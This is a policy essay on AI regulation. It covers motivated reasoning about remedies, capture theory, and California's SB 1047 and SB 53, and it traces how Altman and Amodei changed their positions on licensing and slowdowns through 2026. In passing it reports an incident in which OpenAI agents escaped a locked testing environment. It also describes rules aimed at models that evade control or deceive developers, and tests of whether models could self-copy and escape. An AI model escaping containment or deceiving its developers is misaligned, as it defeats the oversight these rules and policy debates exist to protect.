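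The samples were small. The largest had 188 people, which would mean 47 in each group if they were divided equally between two parties and two policies. A gap of 33 percentage points between groups of that size is unlikely to be chance, but its margin of error is about 19 points either way. The climate experiment is therefore decent evidence that the effect exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of its size.

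Later research gives mixed support. On the Niskanen Center podcast *Episode 3* (2017), the communication researcher Graham Dixon described a related experiment in which his team found that a message about free-market solutions could make conservatives more accepting of climate change, while a message about the scientific consensus made little difference. *Conservative opposition to climate policy may be partially threat based* reports three studies, with 5,110, 299 and 552 participants, in which conservatives and liberals differed in how they weighed the threat of climate change against the threat of climate policy.

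*A cross-sectional and experimental test of a climate policy systems threat account*, an Australian paper, was less encouraging. Its first study surveyed 451 people. Those with some kinds of right-wing attitudes saw climate policy as more of a threat to the economy and their culture, and people who saw it that way were more likely to deny climate change. The second study, with 778 people, tried to produce the effect by showing some participants arguments about those threats, but their beliefs did not differ from those of people who saw no message. This is not a direct failure to replicate Campbell and Kay, because the Australian study varied the arguments against climate policy and did not offer a more attractive policy. The participants may also have heard the arguments before. Still, a correlation between disliking the remedy and denying the problem could arise because people adopt both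 views from their party.

American opinion on AI does not fit a simple version of solution aversion either. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. The Democratic figure was up from 31% in 2021, while the Republican figure had fallen 9 points since 2023. If distrust of the regulator made people deny the danger, Democrats should have become less worried as they lost trust in the government, but they became more worried. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because Democrats who distrust the present government still want more regulation.

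Campbell and Kay's theory predicts that people who dislike a remedy will deny the problem. Someone who says that AI might kill everyone but still opposes a licensing law has therefore avoided the usual form of the bias, which counts in their favour because denial would have been easier.

But bias can instead affect their estimate of the remedy. They may exaggerate how badly a law would work, or how well a cheaper alternative would. Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide* (2019) describes an experiment that comes close to showing the second error. Seventy per cent of participants supported a carbon tax. After they heard about a renewable energy plan that would work through a "nudge", a small change in how people are offered a choice, only 53% did. The result held in a second round. The researchers suggested that people who were generally concerned about climate change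 did not want to pay a lot to solve it, and that an apparently cheap solution made motivated reasoning possible.

The drop alone does not prove bias, because people can reasonably want less of an expensive policy when a cheap one is available. Whether they were mistaken depends on how much the cheap policy would achieve. Similarly, an executive who prefers voluntary commitments by AI companies to a law may have judged the commitments correctly, or may be overrating them because they are cheap.

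### Baptists and bootleggers

Companies often complain about regulation, but some also profit from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that people often want relief through regulation rather than from it. He wrote that London's weavers got such relief from a provision in Magna Carta that set the width of cloth. His title comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day.

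Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he noted that others had used the theory to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. The two groups need not conspire or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have the money and the motive to keep it in force.

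George Stigler, another economist, had already argued more broadly in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. ProMarket (2021), the journal of a research centre named after Stigler, explains the mechanism. A few producers each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they organise, lobby, give to campaigns and hire former officials. Millions of consumers each lose a little and mostly never hear about it. Economists came to call this capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

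Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. A critic in ProMarket thinks his article is worth reading but lists overclaiming first among its five weaknesses. People often conclude from the article that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses, but ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) argues that this is only sometimes true. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version is more useful for AI. His examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) are rules that may do good on balance and still reduce competition. Large firms can more easily afford the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective. Complying with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, cost so much that many small banks closed or sold up. A rule can therefore favour big companies even if none of them asked for it.

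The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in a 2023 essay for a16z, his venture capital firm. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI endangers humanity, and his bootleggers are those who would profit from restrictions, for example through protection from competition. He added that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, since universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after Dodd-Frank.

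Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", so he doesn't share the fear of those who accept the danger but oppose the remedy. They could still accept the warning about bootleggers in full, because it doesn't depend on that opinion.

If a salary makes a safety researcher's testimony suspect, then Andreessen's is suspect too, because his fund invests in AI companies and could lose money if a licensing law kept its start-ups out of the market. Susan Dudley, a former White House regulatory official, applies Yandle's theory to deregulation as well in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She finds the pattern in every administration she worked in, though the moral arguments that win vary considerably between them. In AI policy, a company can cite "innovation" or "beating China" to oppose a law as respectably as another company can cite "safety" to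 support it.

| Remedy | Who might profit if it passes | Who might profit if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Auditors, and developers that already publish their results | Developers with embarrassing results |
| Pre-release approval | Large developers that can afford the process | Start-ups, publishers of open models and their investors |
| Liability | Insurers and the more careful developers | Developers that take larger risks |
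| A pause for everyone | The current leader, whose position it would freeze | Companies about to overtake the leader, and sellers of chips |

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which subjects policymakers discuss, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven described officials deferring to the industry because of its prestige, which is one way people's associates can affect their judgment.

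These are counts of what experts mentioned, so they don't measure how much influence the companies had or whether it changed any law. But they suggest that Andreessen described only half of the problem. An AI company can capture policy by blocking rules as well as by obtaining ones that hurt its rivals.

### When motive matters

A person's motive does not determine whether their argument is sound. If a licensing law would drive small developers out of business, it would do so whether the warning came from a professor or from someone who invests in those developers. Andreessen conceded this, writing that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", but he then questioned his opponents' motives because he considered their position extreme.

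Motive matters more when listeners can't check a claim. An executive may say that a new test would delay every release by a year, when only the company has the engineering records needed to check this. A senator may cite a classified briefing about China. Listeners then have to decide whether to trust the speaker, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker has to gain.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a speaker's interests can affect the weight of a statement. Suppose a listener thinks a rule is equally likely to be workable or unworkable. A company that would lose money from the rule calls it unworkable 90% of the time if it is unworkable and 80% of the time if it is workable. The company's statement should raise the listener's belief that the rule is unworkable from 50% to only 53%. An engineer with nothing at stake might call it unworkable 80% of the time if it is unworkable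 and 20% of the time if it is workable, so the same statement from the engineer should raise that belief to 80%. If the company admits that the rule is workable, the listener's belief that it is workable should rise to 67%, because the admission goes against the company's interest. Once the company publishes its records, people can examine those and largely ignore its motives.

### Five tests

Nobody can observe sincerity directly, but it should affect what people do. Someone who fears AI and honestly thinks a remedy is a bad one should be able to answer yes to most of these questions:

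1. Do they act on the danger, at a cost to themselves?
2. Do they offer a workable alternative?
3. Do they apply the same distrust to remedies that suit them?
4. Do they say what would change their mind?
5. Do they support a revised remedy once someone has removed the fault they named?

Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than speeches. A company could delay a profitable release or give outside evaluators permanent access, as Anthropic has done. Andreessen wrote "Watch their actions, not their words" about people who warn about AI while building it, and he took the mismatch as a sign that they were boasting about the importance of their work. A more innocent explanation is that an executive thinks a less careful rival would take the company's place, so stopping alone would sacrifice a great deal and make nobody safer. This explanation is also very convenient for the executive,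 so it is more believable if the executive supports some way of making the rivals stop too.

Proposing an alternative shows that a person wants the danger reduced and has thought about how. The alternative should be specific enough for others to compare with the remedy the person rejects. Dean Ball's plan for technical defences and private governance is specific enough, while "industry will develop best practices" is too vague. Failing to offer an alternative is easy to excuse, since an engineer can see that a bridge will fall down without knowing how to build a better one. Every available measure might also make things worse, though a person who believes this should be willing to say so openly.

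Consistent distrust of officials is less common. A politician might say that officials know too little about AI to license models, yet trust them to decide which chips China may buy or to write a national rule that overrides state laws. The best defence against the charge of inconsistency is that the tasks differ, because a customs officer can count chips but nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe. That is a good answer if the politician also accepts simpler duties for companies at home, such as reporting accidents.

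Andreessen asked people who fear AI what would falsify their hypothesis, and it is just as fair to ask what would falsify an objection to regulation. Someone who says it is too early to regulate could name a test result or an accident that would show the time had come. Someone who says China would cheat could describe the inspections that would satisfy them. Some honest people will struggle to answer. For example, a fear of tyranny may come from reading a lot of history, and no single event would remove it. Politicians may also keep quiet because they know opponents will hold them to any threshold they name.

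Legislators often amend bills, so the record often shows what an objector did after getting what they asked for. If a company opposes a bill because it would burden start-ups, and the sponsor then exempts start-ups, the company should support the bill or at least oppose it less. If it immediately raises an equally fatal objection that it never mentioned before, it probably had another reason all along. But a bill can have several real faults, an amendment can introduce a new one, and an objector may doubt that the exemption will survive the next legislature. It helps to check whether the objector raised the remaining objections before the amendment.

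For people who accept the danger, the questions about consistent distrust and revised remedies are usually the most revealing. Any bias they have is likely to affect how they judge the remedy, and expensive precautions reveal little about that bias. An executive could spend a fortune on safety out of real fear and still misjudge every law that would bind the company. The same questions apply to advocates, who can be asked, for example, whether they would give up a licensing law if someone showed that it would backfire. A person can also fail all five tests and still be right about the law.

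## California's AI safety bills of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 the bill's author, the San Francisco senator Scott Wiener, introduced a much lighter bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. Several opponents of SB 1047 had accepted in writing that AI could do great harm, so we can compare their stated objections with what they did next to check whether they supported a revised remedy.

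### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by spending over $10 million on further training of a covered model. The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere.

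Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly, along with every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

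The state's Attorney General could sue for damages, a court order or a penalty. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30% for later violations. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. But this was not a licensing system, because each developer judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable.

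### What the objectors wrote

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate it. He argued that federal agencies have the expertise on weapons, that states would compete with them for scarce talent, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back American companies. He also repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Kwon proposed no amendment, and none could have met his main objection, that California should not regulate frontier models at all. He accepted state laws on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

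In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed. It saw a "strong likelihood" that AI would become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it didn't believe that private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody knew enough yet to set the standard for these plans. Its own leaders had spent months drafting one, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

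Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own plans and to face liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic would still have let the state step in before any harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic had requested. It dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. It kept the 72-hour deadline, the checks that cloud companies would have to make on their customers, and whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered too broad. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own version, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It did not ask him to sign. In July it had said that it might not support a bill with only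 some of its amendments, so it had shifted its position in response to a partial concession. Complying with the bill would also have cost Anthropic less than some rivals, because it already had a safety plan and they did not.

Dean Ball had attacked an earlier version of SB 1047 in the spring. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) called its references to models that commit crimes on their own or "escape" from data centres "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He also complained that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability, which is very hard to promise about a general-purpose tool. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead of a guarantee, but Ball still took the critics' side in a podcast debate on the amended bill, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill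 SB 1047*.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected mainly to the size threshold. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

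### How the bill's supporters replied

Two former OpenAI employees replied to the company the day after its letter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They called the talk of an exodus from California "contrived" because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and hadn't carried it out, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for government intervention in 2023. They concluded that the company's complaints didn't "seem in good faith".

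Their point about the commitments is good. If OpenAI already intended to do these things, a legal duty should not have been burdensome enough to drive it out of the state. But a company can interpret its own promise flexibly, while an attorney general may read it strictly, so an honest company could keep the promise and still dislike the law.

Kwon's letter gives a better reason for doubt. As he described them, none of the three bills in Congress that he endorsed as part of his preferred federal approach would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. One would give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third was about AI education.

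Opinion inside the companies was also divided. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms could both be right, since a poorly targeted rule can miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. More seriously, Wiener said he would have welcomed the criticisms from the governor's office while there was still time to change the bill. This is only Wiener's account, but if the office did wait until it was too late to raise them, it probably wasn't trying to get the bill fixed.

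### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
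|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, and had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Required and published, but the developer decides what is in it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
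| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |

SB 53 also forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic had asked for the same 15-day deadline a year earlier.

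Legislators also weakened Wiener's second bill to meet opposition. They removed protections for contractors and an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the threshold, so the law depends mostly on publicity to make companies behave. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

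### Who came round, and why

| Objector | Position before | What changed | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would support SB 1047 only if amended | Many of its amendments to SB 1047 | Judged SB 1047 probably worthwhile, and later supported SB 53 |
| Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 | Much lighter duties, but the same computing threshold | Signed SB 53 |
| Ball | Opposed SB 1047 | Much lighter duties, and more capable models | Supported SB 53 |
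| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 as a matter for the federal government | Much lighter duties, but still a state law | The Assembly committee's summary names it on neither side |
| Five industry groups | Industry opposition to earlier drafts of SB 53 | No audits and a smaller penalty, among other cuts | Two opposed SB 53, and three opposed it unless amended |

The five groups are the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The committee warned that some of them might not have had time to react to the latest amendments, which were only a week old. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* also reported that technology companies were "still quietly pushing back" against the weaker bill. The industry should have had less to object to by then if the heavy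 duties proposed in 2024 had been its only reason to resist.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a critic whose objections legislators addressed. It published a list of the bill's faults, and legislators corrected many of them. Within a month, with little else changed, Anthropic had revised its assessment.

Newsom's change of position is harder to explain in this way. SB 53 keeps the computing threshold that he had called a source of false security, and adds a revenue test that exempts small developers from the fullest duties. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. SB 53 also drops the audits and the shutdown requirement, neither of which he had criticised in his veto message.

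In Newsom's defence, a crude threshold matters less in a law that requires only disclosure, because such a law imposes little on harmless large models. He had also asked for evidence first, and by 2025 he had his experts' report. But the simplest explanation for his signing SB 53 is that it required much less of the industry than SB 1047 would have.

Ball's support for SB 53 has more than one possible explanation. According to Wiblin's summary of their September 2025 interview, he backed the bill because he was impressed by the new "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. His earlier objection about science fiction supports this account. SB 53 still covers models that evade their developers' control or commit serious crimes without human oversight, and it requires reports of some incidents in which a model deceives its developer. Wiener had not removed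 the science fiction, so Ball must either have come to take it more seriously or never have considered it a decisive reason to oppose a bill.

There is also evidence that he would have supported something like SB 53 even without the new models. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, he called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry" and one of the smart ideas to come out of SB 1047. In the 2025 interview he still opposed "big ambitious steps" and thought that computing thresholds would age badly. He feared that an early rule would lock society into a bad arrangement, whereas transparency and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future. He called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

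The lighter bill's smaller demands probably explain more of Ball's support than the new evidence does. That doesn't count against him, since he could have called any state law premature.

In his 2026 essay *2023*, Ball writes that he would favour banning AI development if he thought an AI system could master molecular nanoengineering almost overnight. He doesn't think so, because he expects even a superintelligent system to need slow experiments in the real world. He considers extinction from AI highly unlikely, but thinks some malicious uses might well be catastrophic. His disagreement with advocates of a ban is therefore partly about the danger itself.

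The two bills are a flawed experiment because the law, the models and the political situation all changed between them. Offering Newsom and Ball the audits again in 2025, with the new evidence, would have been a cleaner test. SB 53 did contain audits for a while, but legislators removed them before Newsom had to decide.

### One national rule or fifty state rules

OpenAI's objection was about who makes the rules, so it would apply to SB 53 as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made a similar complaint, calling the bill "premature" and a duplication of federal efforts. Those two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because if federal efforts already did the same work, it was hardly too early for such rules.

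A single national rule has advantages. Federal agencies know more about weapons than a state office does, and a company that had to pass fifty technical tests would spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on safety. Anthropic agreed that in theory these risks might be best handled at the federal level, but it supported state action because it feared Congress would not act in time. Newsom, too, wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without federal action.

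The federal measures that OpenAI cited in August 2024 were also fragile. They were mostly voluntary commitments and an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five months later.

State laws don't prevent Congress from passing a national one, and a valid federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. SB 1047 stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Saunders and Kokotajlo made the same point to Newsom. SB 53 has its own preemption clause, which stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, but only alongside the statewide rules that the bill sets. Wiener and his colleagues evidently accept the case for uniform rules once a rule has been written.

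In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing it with national safety duties. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to revive it through the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and called for a proposal for a national law. It relied on these measures because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

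It did not end state laws on frontier AI. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, names California, New York and Illinois as the states with the strongest such laws. By then, Wiener and the sponsors of the other two laws were asking AI companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, which goes well beyond anything in SB 53.

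The argument for a national law is a reason to write one, but until one exists, it is a weak reason to block state laws. Suppose, for illustration, that a state law removes 10% of the risk, a national law would remove 20%, and the chance of a national law is 60% if the states do nothing. Waiting for Congress then removes 12% of the risk on average. Passing the state law removes 10%, or 20% if Congress later replaces it with the national law. Waiting is better only if the state law would reduce the chance of a national law from 60% to below 20%. A state law seems at least as likely to raise that chance, because companies that face several state laws have a reason to lobby for a single national one.

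The calculation assumes that the state law does no harm, and supporters of preemption make their strongest argument by disputing this. California has only about one in nine Americans, but a law that applies to everyone doing business there can set the rules for the whole country. If the law is bad, companies will build their procedures around it, other states will copy it, and Congress may find it hard to undo. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The objection is serious when a state forbids releases or sets technical standards, but much weaker when it only requires companies to publish a safety plan, because a company can write one plan and send it to every state that requires one.

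## AI executives on government approval and on slowing down, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a federal licensing agency in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI told Scott Wiener that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. Altman called government approval "disastrous" in 2025, and in 2026 he agreed that the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic at first supported disclosure rules and called a slowdown untenable. He later wanted a law that would let the government block a model, and he asked for a slowdown. Neither man withdrew his warnings that AI could do great harm, so they mostly changed their views of the remedies.

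### Altman on licences, approval and pace

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. His proposal went further than SB 1047 later did, because that bill let each developer judge its own models.

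Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and make AI companies seek approval in advance. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

The two answers do not strictly contradict each other. Cruz was asking about a heavy-handed system, whereas Altman had wanted licences only for the most capable models. Someone can favour licensing and still fear a bad licensing law. But Altman did not tell Cruz which narrower kind of approval he would still accept.

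Altman's tone changed again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment in the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society would have time to adapt.

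Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Altman told his staff on 11 September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. Amodei published his essay the next day, and Altman wrote within hours that he agreed. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access to OpenAI that Amodei had offered them at Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. This was still much less than he had asked for in 2023, because companies can arrange outside evaluation without any new agency.

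### Amodei from January to July 2026

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, in which democracies could deny those states advanced chips and use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

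He was just as cautious about regulation. He thought some government action would be necessary but warned that rules often backfire, especially when a technology changes quickly. He recommended limited rules for the time being. Much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that might work.

In February Anthropic dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dated from 2023. The company had promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them, and Frontier Voices' *Competition* describes this as the policy's core pledge. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy gave the related reason that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest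 protections would set the pace.

That reasoning matches the January essay. But a promise like this is meant to hold when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it once that happened.

By June Amodei thought that the evidence had arrived. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that disclosure had been the right approach while nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that it was now time for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at hacking had led Anthropic to restrict access to it in April. He compared frontier models to airliners and wanted the government to treat them much as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft:

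- A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Companies would have to protect their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

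This is pre-release approval in all but name, and a large change for a company that had objected to "pre-harm enforcement" in 2024.

Amodei does well here on one of the tests of sincerity, because he had said in January what would change his mind. But the condition was vague, and he decided for himself when events had met it. Outside evidence partly supports him. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

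*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July signed by staff of several companies, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Over 1,200 people had signed by then, and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, as Fortune (2026) reported.

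They signed as individuals and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted governments to have the means to bring about a slowdown. As The AI Daily Brief summarised their reasons, AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

### What "We Must Pace the Frontier" asks for

Six weeks later Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's faster self-improvement since about the summer. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used the time well.

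Every frontier company should admit embedded evaluators, for example from the testing organisation METR. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Companies in democratic countries should also agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".

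The American and other democratic governments should require the other frontier companies to accept evaluators too, and make it legal for competitors to discuss safety limits with one another. On the same day, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

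Democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to check that they comply. Meanwhile, the United States should not sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and should act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres outside China.

Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the evaluators were a commitment. The rest was a request to other people. Part of it repeats the January essay, which had already proposed that democracies hold China back with chip controls and use the time to be careful. Amodei mostly changed his mind about how much of that time to use.

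The requests concerning China are hard to combine. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Chinese researchers accused Amodei of seeking cooperation and containment at once. Governments can do both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on weapons they were pointing at each other, but China would have to accept limits that leave it behind. Amodei's case for keeping China behind also rests on his claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

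In the November sequel, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that about a week later he said he would support one if it were global, verifiable and included China. That condition would address his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but not another of his objections, that a pause would lose AI's benefits. So he had either come to give that objection less weight or expected nobody to meet the condition.

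### Why a company may refuse to slow down alone

A company can believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first. The argument has five steps:

1. The danger comes mainly from the most advanced models anywhere, so it depends on the fastest developers.
2. If one of several close rivals slows down, the others carry on, and the danger falls very little.
3. The company that slowed down pays the whole cost, as customers, researchers and investors leave for its rivals.
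4. If it was more careful than they are, the most advanced models are now in less careful hands.
5. If all the companies slowed down together, the danger would fall a great deal and nobody would lose their place.

Some invented numbers show what kind of company would act on this. Suppose three companies are equally advanced, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if all of them race, 9.5% if one slows down, 9% if two do and 4% if all three do. Let *s* be the value a company puts on its market position, measured as the extra percentage points of risk it would accept to avoid falling behind its rivals or to get ahead of them.

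A company that slows down gives up a gain worth *s*. Doing so removes only 0.5 points of risk if the other two are racing, but 5 points if they have already slowed down.

| Value of market position (*s*) | If the others race | If the others slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 points | Slows down | Slows down |
| Between 0.5 and 5 points | Races | Slows down |
| Above 5 points | Races | Races |

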